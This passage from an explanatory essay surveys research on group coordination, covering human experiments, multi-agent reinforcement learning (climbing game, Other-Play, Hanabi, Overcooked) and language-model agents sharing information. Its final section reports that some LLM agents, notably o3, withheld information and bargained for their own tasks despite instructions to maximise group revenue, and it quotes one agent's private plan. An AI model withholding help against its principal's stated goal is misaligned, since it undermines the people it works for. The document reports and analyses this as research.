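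Crawford contrasts the median game with the minimum-effort game, in which effort in large groups fell regardless of where it started. One cautious player has little effect on the median but can set the minimum alone. Groups with the same payoffs and similar members can therefore differ in collective capability because of chance differences in the first round.

Precedent can help a group as well as trap it. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, observes that groups that start large never coordinate efficiently in the minimum-effort game, although large firms do manage to coordinate. He started with small groups, let them establish high effort, and then added newcomers gradually. Some of the groups grown this way coordinated well at sizes where groups that started large had failed, though effort eventually collapsed in many of them.

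Slow growth doesn't alter the payoffs for any given set of efforts, so it works by changing what players expect of each other. A newcomer who knows that the group has kept to high effort has a reason to expect that to continue. Later experimenters also reduced the slide towards low effort by making coordination more rewarding, but this does change the payoffs. A player then needs less confidence in the others before risking high effort.

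### Two groups with different words

People who learn to work together may also learn habits that don't fit anyone else's. Weber and Camerer reproduced this in the laboratory in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003). They gave pairs of students the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round, one student (the manager) learned which eight photographs the other (the employee) had to pick out, and in what order, and had to describe them. Both earned $1 minus 1/300 of a dollar for every second the task took, so their payoffs were identical.

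The average time per round fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 seconds by the twentieth. One pair began by describing a photograph at length, mentioning two men, a seated woman and charts on computers, and ended up calling it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same photograph "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling".

The experimenters then merged the pairs in each of 11 sessions. A manager from one pair described the photographs to two employees at once, a former partner and a student from the other pair. The fourth student no longer took part. The average time jumped to 130 seconds. It averaged 111 seconds over the first five rounds after the merger, compared with 52 over the last five rounds before it, and all 11 sessions slowed down. In the last five rounds it was 61 seconds, still slightly slower than before the merger.

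The former partners also slowed down, because they had to wait while the manager explained things to the new employee. One pair had named a photograph "Uday Rao" after a professor it resembled, and the new employee had never heard of him. In another session, the manager kept asking for the photograph with the coffee mugs, but the new employee knew it as the one with a cupboard at the back. When she asked whether it had a cupboard, the manager told her just to look for the mugs.

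Having two employees did not itself cause the slowdown, since in five control sessions, groups of three that worked together from the start were as fast as the pairs. But these sessions don't show how much of the slowdown came from clashing names and how much from the newcomer not knowing the manager's names. Separating the two would require employees who had never named the photographs. Weber and Camerer mention this possibility and suggest that such people might even learn faster because they would have nothing to unlearn.

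The merger also introduced a small conflict of interest. The two employees could finish at different times and earn different amounts, while the manager earned the average of their pay. The former partner did best if the manager used the old names, and the newcomer did best if the manager explained everything. This conflict probably doesn't explain much of the slowdown, since the manager had good reason to help both.

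Before the merger, the students estimated how long the merged groups would take, knowing how fast both pairs had been. The student left out of the merged group could win up to $10 for an accurate estimate. The average estimate was 69 seconds, but the merged groups averaged 86 over the ten rounds. Of the 43 usable estimates, 33 were too low. The pairs had taken 52 seconds in the last rounds before the merger, so the students predicted only half of the slowdown.

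They also tended to blame each other. Employees from the other pair rated how good people were at the task on a nine-point scale, giving their old partner 6.7 and their new manager 4.8. They mistook a failure of collective capability for a lack of individual capability. Sourbut and colleagues' measures similarly count the failure of the two drivers who keep to opposite sides as a lack of individual capability.

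Unlike the players in the minimum-effort game, these students could talk as much as they liked. Talking did repair the damage from the merger, but it took several rounds. Even so, the first merged round was much faster than the first round of the experiment. Communication is slow to help when people don't yet know which of their words the listener won't understand.

### Facts that only one person knows

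A group can also talk freely, in words everyone understands, and still not mention important information. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested this with a design that psychologists now call a hidden profile. Groups of four students had to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had the most good points, but in some groups the experimenters spread these among the members, so that each saw only a few.

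| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full profile** | 8 good points, 4 bad | 4 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| **What each member read** | 2 good points, 4 bad | 4 good, 1 bad | 1 good, 1 bad |

B looked better than A to each member. But each member knew two good points about A that nobody else had seen, and the group would have had all eight if all four had mentioned theirs. The experimenters had warned everyone that the others might have different information.

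The study involved 228 students. When all members read the full profiles, 83% of groups chose A. When members read partial profiles like those in the table, only 24% chose A, and 71% chose B. Discussion slightly reduced support for A among students with partial profiles, from 25% to 20%.

Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if their members disagreed at the start, because they would have more to discuss. They arranged the facts in a further set of groups so that two members would lean towards B and the other two towards C, but only 12% of these groups chose A. Seven groups chose A across both kinds of group with partial profiles. At least two members of each had preferred A from the start, so there was no sign that discussion alone had led any group to discover A's merits.

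One cause is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Stasser and Titus argue that preferences add a bias, because people remember and put forward points favouring the candidate they already support. After the discussion, students with partial profiles remembered more good points about the winner, most of which they had known beforehand.

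These students fell short in collective capability, as Nina and Omar did when they had phones but never used them. They sat in one room with as much time as they needed, and they could have followed a better rule, such as asking everybody to list what they had read before naming a favourite.

The students' preferences were probably similar but not identical. They took part for course credit and earned nothing for choosing A, so the experimenters relied on them to want the best candidate. Even among those who read the full profiles, a third preferred B or C before the discussion, which suggests that the students disagreed about what makes a good president. Some may also have cared about winning the argument. But these differences can't explain the gap between 83% and 24%, because the experimenters assigned students to the conditions at random.

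In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, a question with a correct answer. They too spent more of their discussion on facts everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Later work has found the same pattern. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. They also mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by two standard deviations, which is a very large difference for psychology. Researchers have since given hidden profiles to groups of AI agents.

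### Are some groups better at everything?

Each of these experiments used one kind of task, but a group's collective capability, as defined here, can vary from game to game. Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* whether groups also have a general ability. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources.

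Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in their scores. This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or to that of its most intelligent member. It was more closely related to how well members read other people's emotions, how evenly they shared the conversation, and how many of them were women.

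Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined the evidence for a general factor and found it weak. One of their concerns was that groups with a member who makes little effort will do badly on every task, so scores on different tasks will be correlated even if there is no general ability to cooperate. Such a member has different preferences from the rest of the group, so a low score could reflect poor alignment rather than poor capability.

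In *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) analyzed data from 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and again found a general factor. How a group's members worked together predicted the group's score on this factor better than their individual skill did. The larger sample makes the result harder to dismiss as chance, but Woolley also co-wrote this paper, and more data don't remove the problem of low effort.

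Even a sound general factor would not measure collective capability alone, because a group can also score well when its members are individually good at puzzles. Isolating collective capability would require comparing each group's result with the best the same people could achieve. The experimenters could make this comparison in the minimum-effort game because they had set the payoffs and so knew the best possible result.

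### From laboratory groups to organisations

In real organisations, it is rarely possible to separate the effects of misunderstanding from those of people wanting different things. Weber and Camerer discuss the merger of the carmakers Daimler-Benz and Chrysler, after which the share price fell by about half from its peak and Chrysler began to lose money. Daimler-Benz had a formal style of management and Chrysler a freewheeling one, so their conventions clashed. But the companies also disagreed about pay scales and travel expenses, and Chrysler's staff resented what they saw as a takeover. An observer can't tell how much of the loss came from misunderstandings and how much from these conflicts.

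The students in the experiment had almost no conflicting interests, yet the merged groups still slowed down. Differences in habits are therefore enough to cause a loss, although we can't tell from the experiment how much of the loss at DaimlerChrysler they caused. Weber and Camerer consider their test conservative, since a real company has far more habits to reconcile than names for 16 photographs. But a company has months to reconcile them and can appoint people to do so, whereas the students had ten rounds. A few students asked for a few minutes to talk before the merged rounds began, which many real organisations would have allowed.

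## Experiments with agents trained on one shared reward

People in an experiment may care about things the experimenter isn't paying for, such as winning an argument. Researchers who train computer agents can rule this out by giving all of them the same reward, a number that measures how well the group has done. The agents then have identical preferences by construction, so if they do badly, conflicting preferences can't be the cause.

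The usual method is multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains a group by trial and error. Each agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policies start close to random. The agents act and receive their reward, and a training program makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. This repeats thousands to billions of times. The agents must sometimes explore, meaning they try actions that don't currently look best. Training often finds good policies for problems too large to solve exactly, but it doesn't guarantee the best ones.

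### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998) showed in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* that learners can miss the best outcome even in a game with only nine outcomes. In their climbing game, two agents each choose X, Y or Z, and both receive the payoff in the corresponding cell of the table. The table's last row and column give each action's average payoff against a partner who picks at random.

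| | Second agent: X | Second agent: Y | Second agent: Z | First agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: X** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **First agent: Y** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| **First agent: Z** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| **Second agent's average** | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

Both agents do best if both choose X. But at the start neither knows the table, and each has a partner acting almost at random. An agent that tries X with such a partner earns (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, on average. Z is the only action with a positive average, so both agents learn to choose it.

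Claus and Boutilier's agents began with Z and earned 5. The second agent kept exploring and switched to Y after finding that it earned 6 while its partner chose Z. The first agent then found that it could earn 7 by choosing Y too, and the agents improved no further. If each agent chooses Y 19 times out of 20 and explores X the rest of the time, an agent that tries X earns about −28 on average, because its partner almost never tries X in the same round.

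The agents could stay stuck even if they knew the payoff table. If the first agent expects its partner to choose either X or Y, it should choose X only if it is at least 77% sure that the partner will too. The second agent's threshold is about 73%. Students coordinated easily in the minimum-effort game when effort was free, because choosing the highest effort carried no risk. The climbing game is also a common-interest game, but both agents can lose 30 points if their choices don't match.

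Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners, which recorded only the payoffs of their own actions, with joint-action learners, which also saw their partner's actions and recorded the payoff of each pair. Joint-action learners could therefore learn that the payoff is 11 when both agents choose X, but this made little difference. They still weighted each pair's payoff by how often their partner had chosen its action in that pair, which gave them much the same averages as independent learners.

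One remedy is to make agents optimistic, so that each values an action by the highest reward it could bring if the partner cooperated. X is then worth 11. This works when there is a single best outcome. Claus and Boutilier also used a "penalty game" in which two different matches each give a reward of 10, a third gives only 2, and the agents are penalized if each aims for a different one of the two best matches. Purely optimistic agents did badly because they valued both good actions equally and ignored which one their partner was using. When the agents weighted their optimism by how likely the partner was to match them, they reached one of the two best outcomes every time.

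The problem, now called relative overgeneralisation, still affects methods newer than the simple learners of 1998. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that a modern method reached the best outcome of the climbing game with optimistic updates, while the same kind of method without them settled on a worse one. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the game as a hard test.

### Sharing out the credit

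A single reward for the whole group also makes it hard to tell which agent earned it, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose one robot cook delivers a soup while the other walks in circles. Both receive the same reward, so training makes the first more likely to deliver soup and the second more likely to walk in circles. Over many rounds these errors tend to cancel out, but this takes longer in larger groups, where each agent's own actions have less effect on the reward.

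One way to work out an agent's contribution to a shared reward is to compare the group's reward with what it would have been if that agent had acted differently and the others had not. If one cook delivers soup while a second walks in circles, the second earns no credit, because the soup would have arrived whatever the second cook did. This comparison requires the training program to have access to what every agent saw and did.

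In a simulator, researchers can use centralised training with separate execution. During training, a program called a critic uses data from the whole group to estimate how good each combination of actions is. The researchers then discard the critic, and each agent acts only on its own observations. The critic can learn the climbing game's entire table of rewards, so one might expect this method to solve the game.

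Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if both kinds of critic are accurate, a central critic changes each agent's policy in the same way, on average, as a separate critic that sees only that agent's information. In the climbing game, the central critic correctly assigns a value of 11 to both agents choosing X. But the training program can adjust only one agent's policy at a time, using rounds in which the partner mostly chose something else. Over 50 runs, agents with either kind of critic settled on Z, for a reward of 5. A single controller choosing for both agents always found the reward of 11.

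Central critics can even make learning noisier. In another of the paper's games, two agents make breakfast. The reward is 3 for cereal with milk, 1 for pickles with vodka, and 0 for the other combinations. If the partner picks its drink at random, cereal is worth 1.5 on average, and a separate critic's estimate is always 1.5. A central critic's estimate is 3 when the partner picked milk and 0 when it picked vodka, so the updates vary more around the same average. However, the central critic's estimates are easier to learn. Lyu and colleagues found no significant difference in performance on most of the larger benchmarks they tried.

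Other methods split the group's expected reward into contributions from individual agents or small subgroups. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared several of these methods in a larger climbing game, where the highest reward required all the agents to choose the same action. Every method ranked the poorer actions correctly, but only one recognised the best action, and another gave it a large negative value. A network that treated each combination of actions separately had too many to learn in the time available.

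In the climbing game, only the payoffs are hidden from the agents, and the agents can learn them. The 4 or 6 points they lose are therefore part of the computing gap, because good rules exist but training fails to find them.

### Levers

Two agents that have learned to work together perfectly may still fail with other partners. Researchers usually train cooperative agents by self-play, in which the agents practise only with each other or with copies of themselves. To test whether the agents' skills carry over to new partners, researchers use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. If the agents must succeed without practising together first, the task is called zero-shot coordination.

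Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrated the difference with ten levers. Two agents each pull one without communicating. Both receive a reward of 1.0 if they pull the same one of nine levers, or 0.9 if they both pull the tenth. If they pull different levers, they receive nothing.

Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine levers with a reward of 1.0. Early in training, small random differences make the two agents match on one lever slightly more often than on the others. The reward makes both more likely to pull that lever again, so they match on it more often, until they pull nothing else. A second pair trained the same way may settle on any of the nine, so an agent from the first pair has only a one in nine chance of matching an agent from the second. Their expected reward is 0.11, although each agent gets 1.0 with its own partner.

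The 0.9 lever would have been a better choice because it is the only one of its kind, which is also why Schelling's parachutists chose the single house over the many crossroads. Ordinary self-play doesn't lead agents to choose it, since a pair that can practise together always gains by switching to a 1.0 lever.

Hu and colleagues designed a method called Other-Play to find such choices. It relies on symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a problem that leave it unchanged. Swapping two of the 1.0 levers is a symmetry, but swapping a 1.0 lever with the 0.9 lever is not. Where self-play looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected reward J(π₁, π₂), Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest value of

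average over all symmetries φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. If both policies pull lever 3, relabelling sends the partner to each of the nine 1.0 levers equally often, and the average reward is 1/9. If both pull the 0.9 lever, no relabelling changes the partner's choice, and the reward is 0.9. Mixing the two is no better, because if each agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *x* and otherwise a 1.0 lever, the average reward is 0.9*x*² + (1 − *x*)²/9, which is highest when *x* is 1. To train agents this way, the program gives each agent its own random relabelling of the game in every round.

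In 30 training runs, Other-Play agents learned to pull the 0.9 lever, and they also earned 0.9 when paired with agents from other runs. This is a tenth less than self-play agents can earn with their training partners, but eight times what they earn on average with agents from other runs. The method works only if both agents were trained with Other-Play. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever earns nothing with a self-play agent, and would do better to pick a 1.0 lever at random. Designers still need a shared convention, but it is now about how to train agents and can apply to many different games.

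### Hanabi

The standard test of zero-shot coordination is Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The players try to lay down cards in order from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum score of 25. The third wrong card ends the game. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own. Players can give each other a limited number of hints about colours or numbers, so experienced players read extra meaning into them.

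Hu and colleagues trained 12 models with each of four versions of the Simplified Action Decoder, a leading self-play method at the time. Within each version, every pair of models played 10,000 games. In some versions, the models also had to predict whether each card was playable, which encouraged them to rely on facts about the cards.

| Training | Average score in self-play | Average score in cross-play |
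|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained by self-play lost nearly all their points when paired with agents from other training runs, although both partners were skilled and were rewarded for the same score. Hu and colleagues found from the agents' moves that the partners interpreted hints differently. One agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

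Other-Play relabelled the five colours at random, so a code that gave each colour a different meaning stopped working. This raised cross-play scores and hardly changed self-play scores, but cross-play scores stayed more than 8 points lower. Relabelling doesn't disrupt codes that treat all colours alike. One Other-Play agent, for instance, used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Card prediction, which has nothing to do with symmetry, raised cross-play scores more on its own than Other-Play did, so arbitrary colour codes were only part of the problem.

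### Ties that Other-Play can't break

Hu and colleagues argued that if designers can't agree on labels in advance, the best they can all do is use Other-Play. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that this argument assumes Other-Play has a single best solution, but there may be several incompatible ones.

In their example, two agents each choose between two identical levers in two rounds. Each gains 1 when their choices match and loses 1 when they don't. Goyal and Janssen had pointed out that players of such games who match once can keep matching by both repeating their choice or both switching. Both plans earn 0.5 on average, and Other-Play rates them equally. But if one agent repeats and the other switches after a match, they choose different levers, and their average falls to −0.5.

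In experiments, some training runs learned to repeat and others learned to switch. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties, as well as imperfect training, may explain the 8-point gap in Hanabi.

As a remedy, Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play, scores them all with the same formula and keeps the one with the highest score. The formula has to give the same score to policies that differ only in their labels. In the experiments, it came from a neural network with random settings. With up to 32 policies to choose from, the agents came close to the best possible cross-play reward. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that the method is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues had defined it.

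They nevertheless consider it unsatisfactory, because designers who can agree on an arbitrary formula have already made the kind of prior arrangement that zero-shot coordination is meant to do without. A natural rule, such as preferring the simpler plan, would be less arbitrary and would favour repeating over switching. In a third game, though, every plan that Other-Play rates highest requires one particular agent to give way after a miss, and no natural rule determines which agent. They propose letting designers share general ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds, and admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

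Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. These are obvious in Hanabi, where *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 120 ways of rearranging the colours, but finding them is computationally hard in general. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) managed without a list by training agents at successive levels of reasoning, each responding to the level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues made it work by training all the levels at the same time. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead uses a program that learns the symmetries, including some that go beyond relabelling.

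### Playing with people

Good cross-play scores don't ensure that an agent can work with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent, and did better with the Other-Play agent on 15 of the 20 decks. Yet the same self-play agent had averaged 20.99 when paired with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Agents with the same design probably share habits that people don't have.

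Another common test is Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In the version used in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it, and both receive the same reward for each serving. If both try to step onto the same square, neither moves, so they need to keep out of each other's way as well as divide up the work.

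Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple model of how people play Overcooked and trained some agents to play with it. Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with the human model they did significantly worse than the agents trained with it. The same pattern appeared, though less strongly, when the agents played with real people. The agents trained with the model did better mainly because they adapted to what their partner was doing, whereas self-play agents had learned to expect a partner like themselves.

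Once a person joins the team, a shared score no longer guarantees shared preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup. An agent trained to maximise the score kept adding onions to the pot, and the mixed soups were worth nothing. The failure began with a difference in what the partners wanted, though an observer who saw only the score might attribute it to poor coordination.

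People also find unfamiliar partners difficult. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) paired people of varying skill with either one of two AI agents or a human expert with more than 500 hours of play, in anonymous games of Hanabi. Both agents scored higher than the experts overall. The experts had a clear lead only when they played with other experts, with whom they presumably shared conventions. The groups were small, so these comparisons are uncertain. In Overcooked, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found one method whose agents scored higher with people than an expert human partner did, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

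### Results from 2025

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built artificial partners that play Hanabi as people do (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025). They trained these "human proxies" to imitate players in 101,096 two-player games from a website, then improved them by self-play while penalising drift from human habits. Other researchers can play 1,000 games with the proxies and use a small sample of the human games for training, but they can't see the proxies' code.

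| Partner for the human proxies, two players | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxies | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Agent trained with a model of human players | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Pure imitation of the sample games | 2.12 | 0 |

The most successful method, Off-Belief Learning (2021), used no data from human games. An agent interprets its partner's earlier moves as if a player without any conventions had made them. It therefore takes only the literal meaning from a hint, so secret codes can't develop. Later rounds of training build on this literal understanding one step at a time.

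Other-Play's mean is far below its median, probably because many of its games ended in a third mistake, which counts as zero in this challenge. In a typical game it did much better than its mean suggests. (Hu and colleagues let their human players keep the points they had scored, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.)

The agent trained with a model of human players had only 1,858 two-player games to learn from. An agent trained the same way on all the researchers' games scored 22.59, almost as much as the proxies score with each other, so most of the shortfall came from not knowing the partner's conventions well enough. But the proxies learned from the same games, so real people would be a harder test, and Dizdarević and colleagues say the proxies still need checking against live players. They also tried DeepSeek-R1, a general language model from early 2025, in 100 games. It averaged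 5.43, and 9.91 when its instructions described the website's conventions.

Most of these methods try to prepare an agent for different partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) instead kept the partner the same and varied the environment. In its simplest game, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points by standing on different green squares. Self-play agents learn a fixed habit such as "I go up, you go down" and fail with agents that have the opposite habit. Agents trained with a variety of partners learn to take whichever square the other leaves, but fail if the squares move.

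Jha and colleagues put the agents and the green squares in new places at the start of every game, so agents could not rely on a fixed habit and had to learn something more general. In cross-play on a layout they had never seen, these agents scored 0.931 out of a maximum of 1. An ideal partner would score 0.955, because it would spend 3 of the 100 steps walking to its square. Training took no more computing than ordinary self-play on a single layout.

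Researchers wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different Overcooked kitchens and trained agents in them for 3 billion steps. People scored higher with these agents than with agents trained on a variety of partners, and rated them as more cooperative than agents from any other method in the study.

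## Experiments with language-model agents given one goal

Agents trained on a shared reward learn all their behaviour from that reward. Language-model agents also have habits learned from a huge body of text and from their developers' later training. Experimenters usually give them a goal by writing it in the prompt, the text a model reads before it acts. Ten copies of a model prompted to "maximise the group's revenue" have the same instruction, but they may not act as if they had the same preferences.

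This makes a poor result harder to interpret. If a group of such agents earns little, each agent may have cared more about its own revenue than about the group's, or they may all have tried to follow the instruction and made mistakes. Each may also have acted sensibly given what it expected the others to do, but expected the wrong thing. An experimenter who sees only the total can't tell which of these happened.

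### Models trained on opposite driving rules

In a driving study that Hammond and colleagues report, the experimenters avoided this difficulty by building the cause of failure into the agents. They further trained copies of GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model, on opposite rules for yielding. Pairs trained on opposite rules failed to coordinate in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for pairs without the extra training.

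The agents clashed like a driver who keeps left meeting one who keeps right. Copies of one general model started with mostly compatible habits, and separate training on different rules made those habits incompatible. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the mechanism doesn't depend on a model being weak. However, the experimenters chose rules that were bound to clash, so the study doesn't show how often developers would create such a clash by accident.

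### Ten agents with information to share

Yadav and colleagues tried to make cooperation as easy as possible. In their experiment, ten copies of one model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with its own small share of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. It always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. When an agent holds all four pieces for a task, it can submit the task to add $10,000 to its revenue and receive a new task.

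A public directory lists which agent holds which pieces. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit tasks without limit. Sending costs nothing, and the sender keeps a copy. Every agent's prompt includes instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others.

The best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. An agent that asks in one round can submit in the next, so each task takes two rounds. Ten agents working on two tasks at a time can therefore complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly more than 200 because agents accumulate pieces and sometimes already hold what a new task needs.

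If the agents follow the instruction, they are playing a common-interest game with almost none of the usual obstacles to coordination. They have no equally good options to choose between, they can see who knows what, and every message arrives. If each agent instead cares only about its own revenue, sending information doesn't affect that revenue, so the agent has no reason to help or to refuse. The experiment was meant to show which objective the agents would act on.

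The table gives results for eight models from 2025, each run five times, as a percentage of what the simple program achieved. The last two columns come from a follow-up experiment in which a program took over either the requesting or the sending.

| Model | Agents do everything | Program makes requests | Program sends information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
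| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 completed only a third as many tasks as o3-mini, although it is the more capable model. Across all eight models, output had almost no correlation with general capability, as measured by users' ratings on the website Chatbot Arena (r = 0.16). But eight models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, since the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8.

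The o3 agents answered about 60% of requests but completed few tasks. Unanswered requests greatly reduce the chance of completing a task that needs four pieces. If an agent already holds a tenth of all pieces and has a 60% chance of getting an answer to each request, it obtains any given piece with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, and all four with probability 0.64⁴, or about 17%. Agents can ask again in later rounds, so this doesn't predict their final output. GPT-5-mini answered only 45% of requests but completed more than twice as many tasks as o3. It submitted 95% of the tasks for which it had all four pieces, compared with 45% for o3.

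### Unwilling or unable?

Yadav and colleagues call it a failure of cooperation when agents do badly because they don't send information, and a failure of competence when they do badly because they don't ask for the right pieces or submit finished tasks. An agent that deliberately withholds information isn't pursuing the goal its principal set, so its individual alignment is low. An agent that forgets to submit a finished task lacks individual capability. Neither is a failure of collective capability in the sense that the group can't settle on one of several good plans.

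To separate these failures, the follow-up experiment automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program requests every missing piece, any remaining shortfall should come from agents that don't send what they hold. When a program answers every request, the shortfall should come from agents that ask badly or don't submit. o3 reached 94.9% with the sending automated but only 15.2% with the requests automated. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 understood the task and withheld information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, did well when a program made its requests and badly when it had to make them itself.

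If each condition really isolated one kind of failure, an agent's output when it does everything should be roughly the product of its two scores. For o3, the product is 0.152 × 0.949, or 14.4%, close to the actual 16.9%. The product comes within 10 percentage points of the actual result for six of the eight models. For o3-mini, however, it is 15.8% when the actual result was 50.4%, and for GPT-5-mini it is 17.7% when the actual result was 38.6%. (These products are new calculations from the published scores.)

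o3-mini did almost three times as well when it had to request information itself as when a program requested it perfectly. Withholding alone can't explain this, because o3-mini answered 95% of requests when it did everything itself. When the program made the requests, o3-mini answered 77% of them and submitted only 61% of the tasks it was ready to submit, down from 95%. An agent that holds all four pieces can submit a task without help, so the program's requests also made o3-mini worse at a step that doesn't involve sharing.

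One possible reason is that some models lose track of their own tasks among so many messages, since the program requests every missing piece from every holder in every round. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.1% under the same rules, so at least one model could handle the load.

Automating the sending also makes an agent's job easier, because it no longer has to deal with other agents' requests. When o3 did everything, it submitted 45% of its ready tasks, but it submitted all of them when a program did the sending. Its score of 94.9% shows that it could request and submit when it had nothing else to do, but not that it could do so while also answering nine other agents.

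### Bargaining when sharing is free

Yadav and colleagues also searched 8,807 of the "private thoughts" that each agent had to write down with its actions, looking for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting the agent's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's thoughts and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent planned to "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need."

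This supports their reading of o3, but not of every model they describe as uncooperative. Such phrases appeared in only 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's thoughts and 0.1% of o3-mini's. If o3-mini was deliberately withholding information, its thoughts almost never mentioned it. The runs in this analysis also differ from those in the main experiment, with o3-mini agents completing an average of 27.2 tasks rather than 102.8.

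A search for words such as "leverage" doesn't distinguish a threat to withhold data from a plan to use it well. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that what a model writes may justify its choice after the fact without having caused it.

Even sincere bargaining doesn't prove that an agent has selfish preferences. Suppose Agent A has a piece that Agent B needs, B has a piece that A needs, and both care only about total revenue. If A believes that B will send its piece only in exchange, A can help the group more by insisting on a trade, which completes two tasks, than by giving its piece away, which completes one. If B believes the same about A, both will bargain and lose time because each is mistaken about the other.

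The prompt may have encouraged such beliefs. It describes a company and shows every agent a "revenue board" listing each agent's earnings, with its own entry marked "YOU". A published example of what an agent sees mid-run also includes earlier messages such as "What can you offer in exchange?" Once a few agents start trading, the others see this and may do the same. A language model's training data presumably contains many more stories about rival sales staff than about colleagues who give everything away, so the model may simply have continued a familiar pattern.

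### Three remedies

The experimenters then tried three small changes. One added the best policy to the prompt, written as three short steps. Another paid the sender a $1,000 bonus, a tenth of what a task earned, for each piece of information it shared truthfully. The third limited what agents could see by removing the revenue board, public messages and the agents' records of their past thoughts.

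| Model | Policy in the prompt | Bonus for sending | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
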